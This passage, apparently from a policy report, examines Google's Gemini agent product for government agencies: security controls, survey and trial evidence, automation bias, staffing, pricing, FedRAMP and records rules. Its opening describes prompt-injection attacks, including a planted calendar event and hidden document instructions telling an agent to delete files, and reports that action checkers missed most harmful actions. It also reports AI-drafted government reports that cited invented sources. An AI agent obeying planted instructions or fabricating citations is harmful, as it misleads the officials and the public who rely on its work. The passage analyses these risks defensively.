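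These controls cover Google's own office programs, so an agency that keeps its mail in Outlook would need equivalent controls there. GameBusiness.jp's list of actions that need confirmation does not include creating a single calendar event, the route used in Miggo's attack. Business customers and developers complained that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

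Google is also previewing a check in which a second model compares each proposed action with the user's request and the organisation's written rules. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example, in which a planning document contains hidden instructions for an agent to delete files. The check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends using the check alongside other controls.

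Google's check on actions should work better against an unexpected deletion than against a false figure in an expected payment. When Zhang and colleagues examined two other systems that check actions, the systems blocked only 11 of 173 harmful actions, because most of these actions used the right tool with a wrong detail. Google's check may do better because it considers the whole conversation, but there seems to be no published test of it.

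For a FOIA office, the most dependable protection is probably to leave out abilities the agent doesn't need. The agent has to read widely, and the agency's email archive is full of messages from outsiders, so the office can't realistically keep planted text away from it. But the agent doesn't need to send anything outside the agency, because an officer can email the release copy.

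## Surveys, trials and use inside agencies

Google has named only two early users of Gemini for government services, Missouri and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They are in the best position to tell other agencies how well it works, but neither appears to have published results.

Reports differ on how far HHS and Missouri have got with the product. Will wrote that Google described it as "already used" by HHS, while EconoTimes, citing Nextgov/FCW, reported that HHS and Missouri had been testing it for several weeks. Both could be accurate, since a test on real files is a kind of use. But a few weeks is too short to discover some of the most serious errors. People rejected for food assistance have 90 days to ask for a hearing, so a wrong rejection in the first week of the test might not have been discovered by the time of Google's announcement.

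Tim Marczewski, Missouri's director of AI and innovation, said that automating routine work was helping the state deliver services faster. This is the closest thing to a result, but EconoTimes gave no figure with it, and Marczewski may have meant the state's automation in general.

Missouri used earlier Google AI tools in benefits portals and a contact centre when it rebuilt how people apply for and renew benefits, according to StateScoop's *Improving Citizen Services for Human Services*. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Google Gen AI Live & Labs*, relayed a claim from a Google event that wait times at Missouri's Department of Social Services had fallen by 70 percent. The claim was made 19 months before Google announced the new product, so it is evidence about other tools.

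Even for those tools, wait time is an incomplete measure, because it falls both when a chatbot answers callers' questions and when it annoys them so much that they hang up. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the department's call-centre failures unlawfully kept people from getting food assistance, because applicants could not get through for a required interview. The number of completed interviews would be a better measure of whether the service had improved.

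HHS has several AI projects, so if it announces next year that AI has saved its staff time, readers will need to check which project it means. The department has published a FOIA test without naming the supplier. *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in June the department also planned a pilot to learn how such employees use advanced features and what it would take to offer those features across the department.

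### How many agencies use agents

Testers have reported little, so Google and its partners often cite surveys instead. In a survey by Google, theCUBE Research and ECI Research, 96.3 percent of agencies had deployed AI agents in some form, but only 9 percent had adopted them across the whole agency.

There seems to be no public account of how many people answered, how the researchers chose them or what counted as deployment. Despite its apparent precision, the 96.3 percent figure could come from a sample of just 27 agencies, with 26 of them counted as deploying agents. Google sells agents to these agencies, and theCUBE Research has some connection to Google, whose Chris Hein appeared on its podcast in May. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets ‘agentic workforce’ with Gemini for government push* (2026) describes the episode, which was about Gemini for Government.

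The 9 percent figure is probably more useful to a buyer, because one office trying one agent would put its agency among the 96.3 percent. Together, the figures suggest that most agencies are experimenting but few have changed how the whole organisation works.

Other surveys with Google's backing give much lower figures for agents. Government Executive's *Reinventing Government* presents a paper by Google and Accenture Federal Services in which 37 percent of 200 federal executives said they had agents in production. *Key insights from our inaugural survey on the ROI of AI* (White, 2026) reports that 55 percent of the 251 public-sector leaders Google surveyed said their organisations were using agents. Real growth between surveys may explain part of the difference, but "in production" is also a much stricter test than "in some form".

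These are also percentages of people, not of agencies. The 200 executives worked at 28 agencies, an average of about seven per agency. If seven colleagues at one department know about the same agent, they add seven "yes" answers for one deployment.

In its headline, Google's *New Google Public Sector research shows that nearly 90% of federal agencies* (Kelly, 2026) wrongly presents the answers of 250 federal IT leaders and "influencers" as a count of agencies that already use AI. *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) describes the same figure as the share of respondents who had adopted AI or intended to, so it also counts those who only planned to use it.

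The people who answer such surveys often have a stake in the answer. Salesforce, which competes with Google in this market, cites a survey of 118 US government leaders by the research firm IDC. Of those leaders, 97.5 percent made decisions about AI or belonged to the team leading its adoption. They know their agency's AI best, but a negative answer would mean admitting that their own project had failed.

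Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Many are for back-office work. The lists are a better guide to adoption than a vendor's survey, but they don't measure results.

### Did productivity double?

The first version of Google's survey claim about productivity was wrong. *A New Era* (Dahut, 2025) stated that 46 percent of public-sector respondents said generative AI had at least doubled productivity. Futurum's *Google Public Sector Launches a New Era of Mission Ready AI* (2025) repeated the figure as a share of all public-sector organisations surveyed.

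White's later post gives a smaller base for the 46 percent figure. Of the 251 leaders, 176 (70 percent) said generative AI had improved productivity, and Google asked only those leaders about the size of the gain. The 46 percent is therefore about 81 people, or 32 percent of all respondents. Moon used the correct base in June 2026. Google asks readers to register for the full report, but White's footnotes confirm the base by listing the questions and the number of people who answered each one.

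Even 32 percent is too generous. The question began "When gen AI helped your employees increase productivity", and asked for the approximate average increase over a sustained period. A leader whose press office writes twice as many releases with AI could answer "100 percent" even if the rest of the organisation had gained nothing. The answers were also estimates by senior leaders, who may never have measured output before adopting AI.

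Campus Technology's *Google Cloud Study Suggests Early Agentic AI Adopters See Better ROI* (2025) describes a Google survey, conducted between April and June 2025, of 3,466 leaders in 24 countries whose organisations already used generative AI. The 251 public-sector leaders were probably among them, since Dahut attributed the same percentages to a Google study of eight industries. If so, the survey left out public bodies that had not adopted generative AI, and an unknown number of the 251 worked outside the United States.

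The claim is also now made about agents, although the survey's productivity question was about generative AI, which includes ordinary chatbots that help with emails. Google Public Sector promotes the survey as evidence of the impact of "agentic AI", "from doubling employee productivity" to detecting threats. Government Executive's *The public sector agentic era* (2026), a sponsored article, also credits agents with the doubling.

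The survey is still some evidence of a benefit, because seventy percent of these leaders reported some improvement and it is unlikely that all of them imagined it. But a benefits office that doubled its productivity would decide twice as many cases with the same staff, or the same number with half the staff. Either change would show up in its published statistics, and an agency considering Google's product could ask for an example.

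### Minutes saved in trials

Governments have run their own trials of AI assistants, mostly of Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. These tools are simpler than Google's agents, but they do some of the same work, such as drafting and summarising. Two of the best-known government trials relied on employees' own estimates of the time they saved. Experiments at private organisations have measured time more directly:

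| Trial | Who took part | How it measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, ChatGPT, 2024 | 175 state employees | Employees' estimates | 95 minutes saved on days they used it |
| UK Government Digital Service, Copilot, 2024 | 20,000 civil servants | Employees' estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, Copilot, 2025 | 7,137 workers at 66 firms, with access assigned at random | Software records | Two hours a week less on email for those who used it |
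| METR, coding tools, 2025 | 16 experienced programmers, with AI allowed on randomly chosen tasks | Recorded task times | Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI |

The Pennsylvania and British results are closer than they look, because Pennsylvania counted only the days on which employees used ChatGPT. If employees used it two days in five, they would save an average of 38 minutes a day over the whole week.

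Self-reported savings can be badly wrong. In the experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, programmers using AI tools spent about 71 minutes on work that would have taken an hour without them, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people's ability to judge how long their own work would have taken without AI has presumably improved less.

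The Copilot experiment, however, gives some support to the British estimate. Its saving of two hours a week is 24 minutes a day, close to what the civil servants reported, although it covers only email. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and software records make the result hard to dismiss. It seems reasonable to expect an office assistant to save a regular user about half an hour a day. An agent that gathers records from several systems could save much more on the right task, but nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of one in a government office.

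Britain's Department for Business and Trade measured both the quality of work and the time it took in its own Copilot trial. Staff with Copilot wrote summaries faster and better than staff without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no good evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. The comparisons involved few people, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but an average time saving across all tasks would have hidden the poor results on spreadsheets, which grant audits depend on heavily.

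### From minutes to better services

Saving staff time does not always shorten waits for the public. If an AI agent saved each of a permit office's 50 employees 26 minutes a day, the office would gain almost 22 hours of staff time a day, or nearly three full-time jobs. But if every permit needed a site inspection and the office had only two inspectors, applicants would wait as long as before. The office would have to use some of the saved time for inspections, which might mean retraining staff or changing their job descriptions.

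Dillon and colleagues found something similar in private firms. Copilot users spent less time on email and worked less outside normal hours, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work they did. Working fewer extra hours benefits employees and may persuade some to stay in an overstretched office, but claimants waiting for a decision would not notice a difference.

Correcting mistakes can also use up the time saved. If an agent saves ten minutes on each of 1,000 decision letters, the office gains about 167 hours. If 20 of those letters contain errors that each take five hours of phone calls, corrections and hearings to resolve, the gain falls to about 67 hours. That figure leaves out the harm to a family that went without benefits while the office corrected its letter.

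A trial at a benefits office should record the number of days from application to decision, the share of decisions that officials later reverse, and the number of eligible people who give up. The office would need to start recording these before it turns on the agent. It could also introduce the agent in half its teams, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest for a few months. A preview with limited places has to leave some teams waiting anyway, though an office with a backlog may dislike holding back a useful tool.

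### A million users and a million hours

The largest government deployment of Google's AI for office work is probably on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform. It offers Gemini for Government, the older product, for unclassified work. Moon wrote that more than three million civilian and military personnel have access. Google reported in a March 2026 post that the platform had passed one million unique users in just over a month, and listed uses such as summarising long documents, preparing briefings for leaders and writing first drafts of acquisition papers.

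That is fast adoption for government software. But a unique user may have logged in once, after an order or an email from a superior, and never returned. Two-thirds of the people with access had not yet tried the platform. The post says that personnel are "reclaiming their time" but not how much. A count of people who still used the platform every week after six months would be more informative, and the Defense Department should be able to produce one easily.

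The platform also lets personnel without programming skills build agents. This is closer to the new product, but Google again describes what people can build without saying how well the agents work.

At Google's October summit, Ed Forst, head of the General Services Administration (GSA), said the agency was "at the doorstep" of being able to say it had saved a million hours of work in its first year. Will's report includes no method for the figure, and Forst did not say which tools had saved the time or whether he was counting only GSA staff.

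A million hours is about what 480 full-time employees work in a year. If 10,000 people each saved the 26 minutes a day that the British civil servants estimated, they would save 997,000 hours over 230 working days. There is no evidence that GSA calculated its figure this way, but a total of this kind is only as reliable as the estimate per person, and multiplying a guess by 10,000 makes it look much more reliable than it is.

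### How well people check automated advice

Google promises that employees will make the consequential decisions, and its partner agents are supposed to wait for a person's approval at each consequential step. This protects the public only if the person notices when the agent is wrong. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and were shown ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the supplied rating was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Experience helped, but the experts still made many errors they would probably have avoided without the supplied ratings.

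Better AI can make this worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort on each application, and their judgments were less accurate than those of recruiters with weaker AI. Checking applications for missing or inconsistent documents is similar work. If an agency's agent improves from 90 to 98 percent accuracy, employees will probably check its work less carefully, and the remaining errors may then be more likely to get through.

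However, in an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits, which may have made civil servants unusually wary of algorithms. The result is still useful because people also defer to colleagues. If supervisors already sign whatever a junior employee drafts, their office will not necessarily become less careful when an agent writes the draft.

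The order of work may matter, because the agent cannot influence a grants officer's first judgment if the officer decides whether a cost is allowable before seeing the agent's answer. Doing this for every expense would remove most of the time saved, but an officer could do it for one expense in twenty and all the large ones. The office could also use the disagreements to find where its agent is weak.

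### Errors that got past reviewers

Governments have already published AI-assisted reports with errors that a basic check would have caught.

In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again commission, chaired by the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web links. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version. Officials did not confirm using AI, but the traces are strong evidence that somebody did.

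Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed in a revised version that it had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte is one of the firms Google named to help agencies adopt Gemini for government services.

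In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner used AI to help draft a policy on mobile phones in schools, and the draft cited studies that did not exist. She said she had noticed the problem and sent out corrections before the state board voted, but reporters found false references in the corrected version too.

These cases cannot show how often AI-assisted reports go wrong, because nobody knows how many such reports there are, and people made up references long before chatbots. None involved Google's new product, which is more likely to miss a rule than to invent a source. The cases do show that a promised human review can fail simply because nobody opens the sources. The health report had more than 500 references, which one person could have looked up in about nine hours at a minute each.

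### Review after staff cuts

An IT official at the Agriculture Department (USDA) has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to the headline of another FedScoop article by Will. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* reported that more than 28,000 employees have left USDA since the start of the second Trump administration, and that even after new hiring it has nearly 16,000 fewer people.

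USDA officially takes the opposite position, telling the public that human judgment and oversight remain essential in all its activities involving AI and that it does not use AI to replace its workforce. Both statements could be sincere, and the department could still find that it no longer has enough people to review everything it intends to.

Findings from USDA's inspector general give some reason to doubt that other safeguards would make up for thinner review. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* found that the department had not fully implemented the security and governance controls that federal standards require for AI systems. Government Executive (2026) reported that the department had no policy on generative AI and had prioritized using the technology over setting up controls.

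Officials elsewhere disagree about how far to rely on AI. "We'll never take the human being out of the equation," said Melody Bell, who runs a business centre for the Energy Department's environmental clean-up programme, according to FedScoop. Another part of the department uses AI in place of a large team of programmers to speed up its emergency reports. The chief information officer of the department's nuclear security agency expects AI to lead to staff cuts.

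The best reply to the USDA official is that agents give employees time for review. If an agent gathers the documents and compares the figures, the employee can spend the whole day on judgment. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made a broader version of this case in Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025), saying the administration is "100%" looking to AI to make up for the loss of thousands of employees.

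Whether the reply works depends on how the agency uses the time saved. Suppose a caseworker spends 400 minutes a day on 20 applications, or 20 minutes on each. If an AI agent prepares the files, a careful review takes 12 minutes, or 240 minutes for all 20. The caseworker then has 160 minutes for difficult cases, and the public gets better service.

If the agency also cuts half its caseworkers, each remaining one has 40 applications a day and only ten minutes for each, less than a careful review needs. In this example, the agency could cut up to 40 percent of its caseworkers before review suffered, but only if the AI agent saved eight minutes on every application and nobody was ill or on holiday. At USDA, many employees left before any AI agent had been shown to save that much time, so the department would first have to fill the gap they left.

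The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* argues that effective oversight is harder in an agency that has lost expertise as well as staff. An employee with 20 years in a benefits office may remember that the state changed its rule on student households last spring. A new employee who didn't know about the change, with the same ten minutes to review the case, would see that the citation matched the agent's answer and approve it.

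The USDA official is probably right about some of the work. Nobody needs to approve every search an agent runs or every meeting summary, and requiring it would only teach staff to click "approve" without looking. It makes more sense to use scarce reviewers where a mistake is hard to reverse, such as rejecting an application or releasing a record, and to check a random sample of everything else. The sample would miss some errors, but it would show when the error rate was rising.

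An office can also test whether its reviewers catch errors. Airports test security staff by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images they watch. A benefits office could put 50 files with known errors into a month's work, without telling the reviewers which ones, and remove them before any decision went out. Catching 45 would give the agency some basis for saying that a human checks the agent's work. If the reviewers caught only 15, the agency would need to give them more time or fewer cases before connecting the agent to anything that affects people's benefits.

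## Prices, security approvals and government rules

An agency needs a contract, a budget and a security approval before it can use Gemini for government services, and Google has published little about any of them. A week after the announcement, Digital Matters noted that Google had not announced a price or an authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. The closest public guide is the deal for the older product, Gemini for Government.

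### The 47-cent deal

Under OneGov, a federal agency pays $0.47 for a year of Gemini for Government, regardless of how many employees it has. Agencies also get 20 percent off Google's own cloud services.

The deal's end date has moved several times. GSA announced in August 2025 that the offer would run through 2026, and in May 2026 its online list of the deals, *OneGov IT*, gave the end date as 31 December. By August GSA had changed it to 30 September. The first extension, in September, ran to 15 November, still earlier than first announced. Two days after the deal expired, GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027, as Will reported. Google declined to explain, and GSA did not immediately respond. An agency that uses the deal should check the dates in its own order.

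GSA's deal with Google probably does not cover Gemini for government services. GSA's lists name only Gemini for Government, and Google announced the new product separately while the deal was running. But the deal also includes Google's "AI platform and tools", a term vague enough that Google could add the new product later. A federal buyer should get written confirmation of whether the deal covers it.

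State and local agencies cannot use the deal at all. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026, shows that Google's main rivals now offer them more ("SI" again stands for super intelligence):

| Product | Price | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
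| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |

Missouri could therefore buy ChatGPT or Claude at the discount GSA arranged, but would have to negotiate its own price with Google for Gemini for government services.

### What an agency might pay later

*Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, from the reseller Carahsoft, gives the renewal terms for the older product. The standard set-up includes 1,000 users, and an agency can add more at no cost during the promotion. When the promotion ends, the agency must renew at a price per user, which Carahsoft does not state.

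In a 2025 legal challenge to the OneGov deals, Ask Sage, a competing AI supplier, argued that commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025). At those prices, an agency with 5,000 users would pay $1.2 million to $2.1 million a year. Ask Sage had a reason to emphasise high prices, and large buyers can often negotiate, so the real figure may be lower.

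Google could also charge by usage, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. These companies bill by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If a FOIA office has 400 documents of 1,500 words each to review, an agent would process about 800,000 tokens to read them all once. Reading them three times, to search, redact and check, would take about 2.4 million tokens, as many as 240 policy questions at 10,000 tokens each. Usage charges would so suit an office that asks occasional questions, while a FOIA office would probably prefer to pay per user.

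GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits. For records work, the office would need to know what happens when the agent reaches its limit. If it stops after 300 of the 400 documents, it has to report that clearly, or an officer may assume the results are complete.

### Savings and dependence

GSA argues mainly that the cheap deals let agencies try a tool before committing to a lengthy purchase. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said this in September, when GSA announced the new OpenAI agreement. She has also argued that the government loses bargaining power when each agency negotiates separately. Both arguments are reasonable, particularly for a product with no published error rates, which agencies have to test themselves.

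The savings estimate is weaker evidence. GSA puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI deals that gave roughly 3.5 million employees access, or about $400 per employee. GSA did not explain its method in the announcement, but it may have counted close to a full year's commercial price for everyone with access, since Ask Sage's prices work out at $240 to $420 a year. If this guess is right, agencies would never have spent most of the $1.4 billion, because few would have bought a licence for every employee. Most people with access to the Defense Department's AI platform, for instance, had not tried it by March.

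Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, thinks the low prices hide the real cost. She argues that employees build their routines around a tool while it is cheap, which leaves the agency little power to refuse a higher price later (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). Federal purchasing rules already warn about "buying-in", where a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the money later. Withdrawing a popular tool is also risky, because an employee who loses Gemini might paste case files into a personal account instead. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

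GSA denies that OneGov locks agencies in, since they can choose other products and must still follow the normal ordering procedures. That is true, but being allowed to switch does not lower the cost of switching, which is Tillipman's concern.

The renewals so far support parts of both arguments. The nearly free prices did not last: OpenAI went from charging $1 per agency to charging half of its normal usage rates, and Anthropic replaced its nominal fee with a 40 percent discount. But Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that Anthropic required no minimum purchase, and OpenAI's offer has no minimum either and lasts 27 months. Suppliers whose customers could not switch would have had little reason to offer these terms, which suggests that competition still gives the government some bargaining power. However, agencies with a percentage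 discount would still pay more if the list price rose. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base renewal prices on usage during the promotion. An agency that had encouraged everyone to use the tool would then face a larger bill.

### Which parts an agency could take to another supplier

Tillipman was talking mainly about habits and did not expect the deals to tie agencies to one product technically. Agents could create stronger technical ties, because an agency builds skills, connectors and workflows around them.

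Skills should be the easiest part to move, because an agency can copy their files. But the same text may work differently with another model. For example, adding examples to a redaction prompt helped Qwen but lowered Gemini's recall. The agency would therefore have to retest every important skill.

An agency that switched suppliers could probably adapt a custom connector built with the open Model Context Protocol to work with the new supplier's agents, but it couldn't take Google's ready-made connectors with it. It would also have to set up permissions again and re-index any data it had copied into Google's index. It would have less to rebuild if it had used live search instead of copying the data.

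Custom agents are likely to be the hardest part to move to another product. A workflow drawn in Google's tool may not open in any other product, and an agency can move a partner's agent only if the partner supports another platform. Keeping a plain description of each workflow outside Google's system, along with the test files and correct answers, would help. An office could then run a rival product on the same 50 closed cases to find out what it would lose by switching.

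The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent agencies a memo on buying AI, M-25-22, that includes protections for interoperability, the ability of different suppliers' systems to work together, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). A contract for Google's product could require the company to hand over skills, workflows and logs in a format that other software can read.

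### What a FedRAMP authorisation covers

To get a FedRAMP authorisation, a cloud provider documents how its service meets a standard set of security controls, about 400 of them at the High level. An independent assessor tests the controls, and the government reviews the results. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, but each agency still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data. A senior official records that decision in an authority to operate.

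The authorisation applies within a boundary, which is a defined set of services and the systems that run them. GSA describes Google Cloud Platform products as authorised at FedRAMP High, but a new Google service may not have the same approval, and an approved service may not keep it when an agency connects it to something outside the boundary. Gemini for Government, for example, is limited to two authorised data stores.

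Gemini for government services combines several parts, and an agency would need to check each one:

| Part | What the agency needs to know |
|---|---|
| The Gemini model | Whether the authorisation includes the version in use |
| The Gemini Enterprise app | Whether it includes preview features or only finished ones |
| Connectors and live search | Which of them the agency may use at its security level |
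| A partner's redaction agent | Where it runs, and whether the partner has its own authorisation |
| SharePoint, Salesforce and other sources | Whether the agency's edition has a separate authorisation |

FedRAMP's public Marketplace is the official list of authorised cloud offerings and the services within them. Buyers can ask Google for the exact name of every component and check each one against that list. A sales page is a poor substitute. Carahsoft promotes the older product's "enhanced FedRAMP High security features", but a product can have such features without being authorised. Google's press release promises that the new product "will meet the highest security and compliance standards required", as Will reported. The future tense suggests that some of the work was unfinished in October.

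GSA tells federal buyers that cloud providers must have a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one, so the lack of one does not necessarily rule out a trial. FedRAMP does not bind Missouri directly, but a state office that handles federal tax data must meet the Internal Revenue Service's security rules, which draw on FedRAMP. An authorisation would be evidence about security controls, not about whether the agent finds the right records or redacts the right passages.

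### Terms for products in preview

Under its standard terms, Google has offered preview cloud features with limited support, no warranty and none of its usual service guarantees. It could change or withdraw a feature without notice. It also advised customers not to use previews to process personal data, or data subject to special legal rules, unless it said otherwise. Google has allowed personal data in some generative AI previews, so an agency can't assume that this one allows or forbids it.

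For this product, almost every useful test involves such data. A benefits application contains income and medical details, and a FOIA file needs redaction because it contains private material. HHS and Missouri may have negotiated special terms, but these do not appear to be public. An agency without clear written permission could start by testing the policy search on published rules and the intake check on invented applicants. Invented files are usually tidier than real ones, so they would probably make the intake check look a little better than it is.

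Because the preview comes with no guarantees, Google could withdraw a feature on day 15 of a FOIA request, and the agency would still have to decide by day 20. During the preview, the office should keep enough staff, and its older search software, to finish requests without the agent.

### Federal rules on using and buying AI

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two memos, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. They replaced two memos from the Biden administration. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) contrasts a "forward-leaning" approach with the earlier "risk-averse" one, and includes a promise to keep strong protections for privacy and civil rights.

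Both memos still seem to apply. OMB listed them among its memos in July 2026, and GSA cited them in late November. M-25-22 also bars suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. This gives federal agencies stronger protection than Google's own promise does.

OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to set up a way for employees to report outputs that break these principles. It also tells agencies to ask suppliers for basic documentation about their models, so a federal buyer has a good reason to ask which Gemini model the product uses. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

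GSA may go further and make suppliers responsible for other companies' AI, under a contract clause it proposed in June 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the proposal drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which supplies data software to the government, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. A trade coalition objected that contractors often can't stop an AI provider's staff from reading content or make the provider disclose a system's intermediate steps.

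These objections have some merit, but agencies need someone to take responsibility. If an SZNS redaction agent running on Google's platform exposes a patient's name, the agency should not have to work out afterwards which company is liable. The clause was still a proposal in August. Until GSA decides on it, an agency can assign responsibility in its own contract.

### A policy search and an eligibility check

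M-25-21 sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For these uses, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. The label applies to individual uses, so one product can have both high-impact and other uses. When buying a system, agencies must judge whether it is likely to have high-impact uses, as MeriTalk explained.

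An employee at a federal benefits agency might ask the agent which manual section defines a household, then read that section and apply it. This search would normally fall outside the high-impact category because the employee bases the decision on the manual. But if employees routinely copy the agent's answer into decision letters without opening the manual, the answer has become the basis for the decision, regardless of what the agency called the tool when it bought it.

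An agent checking eligibility might compare an applicant's pay statements with the income limit and recommend rejection. Losing a benefit is a significant effect, so the agency should treat this use as high-impact. The agency might argue that the agent only supports an employee, who makes the final decision. In August, Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the government's personnel office had taken a similar view of hiring, saying that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact.

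That reasoning would be risky for benefits, because automation bias could lead employees to accept the agent's recommendations too readily, leaving the agent to make the decision in practice. The agency could check for this by counting how often employees depart from the recommendation. If they depart from it in 2 of 1,000 cases while an independent review finds errors in 30 of those cases, the recommendation is in practice the principal basis for the decision.

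M-25-21 lets agencies run small, time-limited pilots without meeting all its requirements for high-impact AI, provided the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. A federal agency in Google's preview might qualify. The exception makes sense for a trial in which employees decide every case before they see the agent's answer, but it is harder to defend when applicants can lose benefits because of an untested recommendation.

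The OMB memo applies to federal executive branch departments and agencies, so it does not bind Missouri. Other federal rules apply to the state's benefits programmes. In food assistance, federal law requires public employees hired under a merit system to decide who is eligible. The state must also give people notice before it cuts their benefits and offer them a hearing. Missouri could use an agent to prepare the file, but it could not leave the eligibility decision to Google's software or to a consultant running it.

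### Prompts and outputs as government records

Federal agencies also have to decide which of an agent's traces to keep. The National Archives issued guidance on this in August 2026, but it offers no single rule for all cases (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Using AI does not in itself create a federal record. According to the *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, material's status as a record depends on whether the agency relies on it in a decision, uses it for official business, circulates it or puts it into an agency system.

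An employee who asks Gemini what an abbreviation means and then closes the window probably creates no record that the agency must keep. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes an exception for using AI for "personal convenience". A recommendation to reject an applicant is different because the employee relies on it and is likely to add it to the case file. The agency may need to keep the prompt too, since "check this application" and "find reasons to reject this application" could produce different answers from the same documents.

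An agency can destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Some schedules let an agency destroy an "intermediary" record as soon as it has created the record that follows from it. A FOIA office might conclude that it can delete the agent's proposed redactions once an officer approves the final version. Even if this is lawful, the office would lose the evidence of how often its officers corrected the agent. It would be wiser to keep the proposals at least until the appeal deadline passes, and the office should make sure that Google's automatic deletion settings do not remove them sooner.

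The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act. FOIA uses a different test, so a requester may be able to obtain a prompt that the agency had no duty to preserve, if the prompt still exists when the request arrives. Once the request arrives, the agency can't delete the prompt to avoid releasing it.

Missouri's agencies follow the state's records law and retention schedules, and the Sunshine Law covers electronic records. For food assistance, federal rules also require the state to keep programme records for three years. If a caseworker saves an AI agent's income comparison in an applicant's file, the state should keep it with the rest of the file. The contract with Google has to let Missouri export these records, because a preview could end long before the three years are up.
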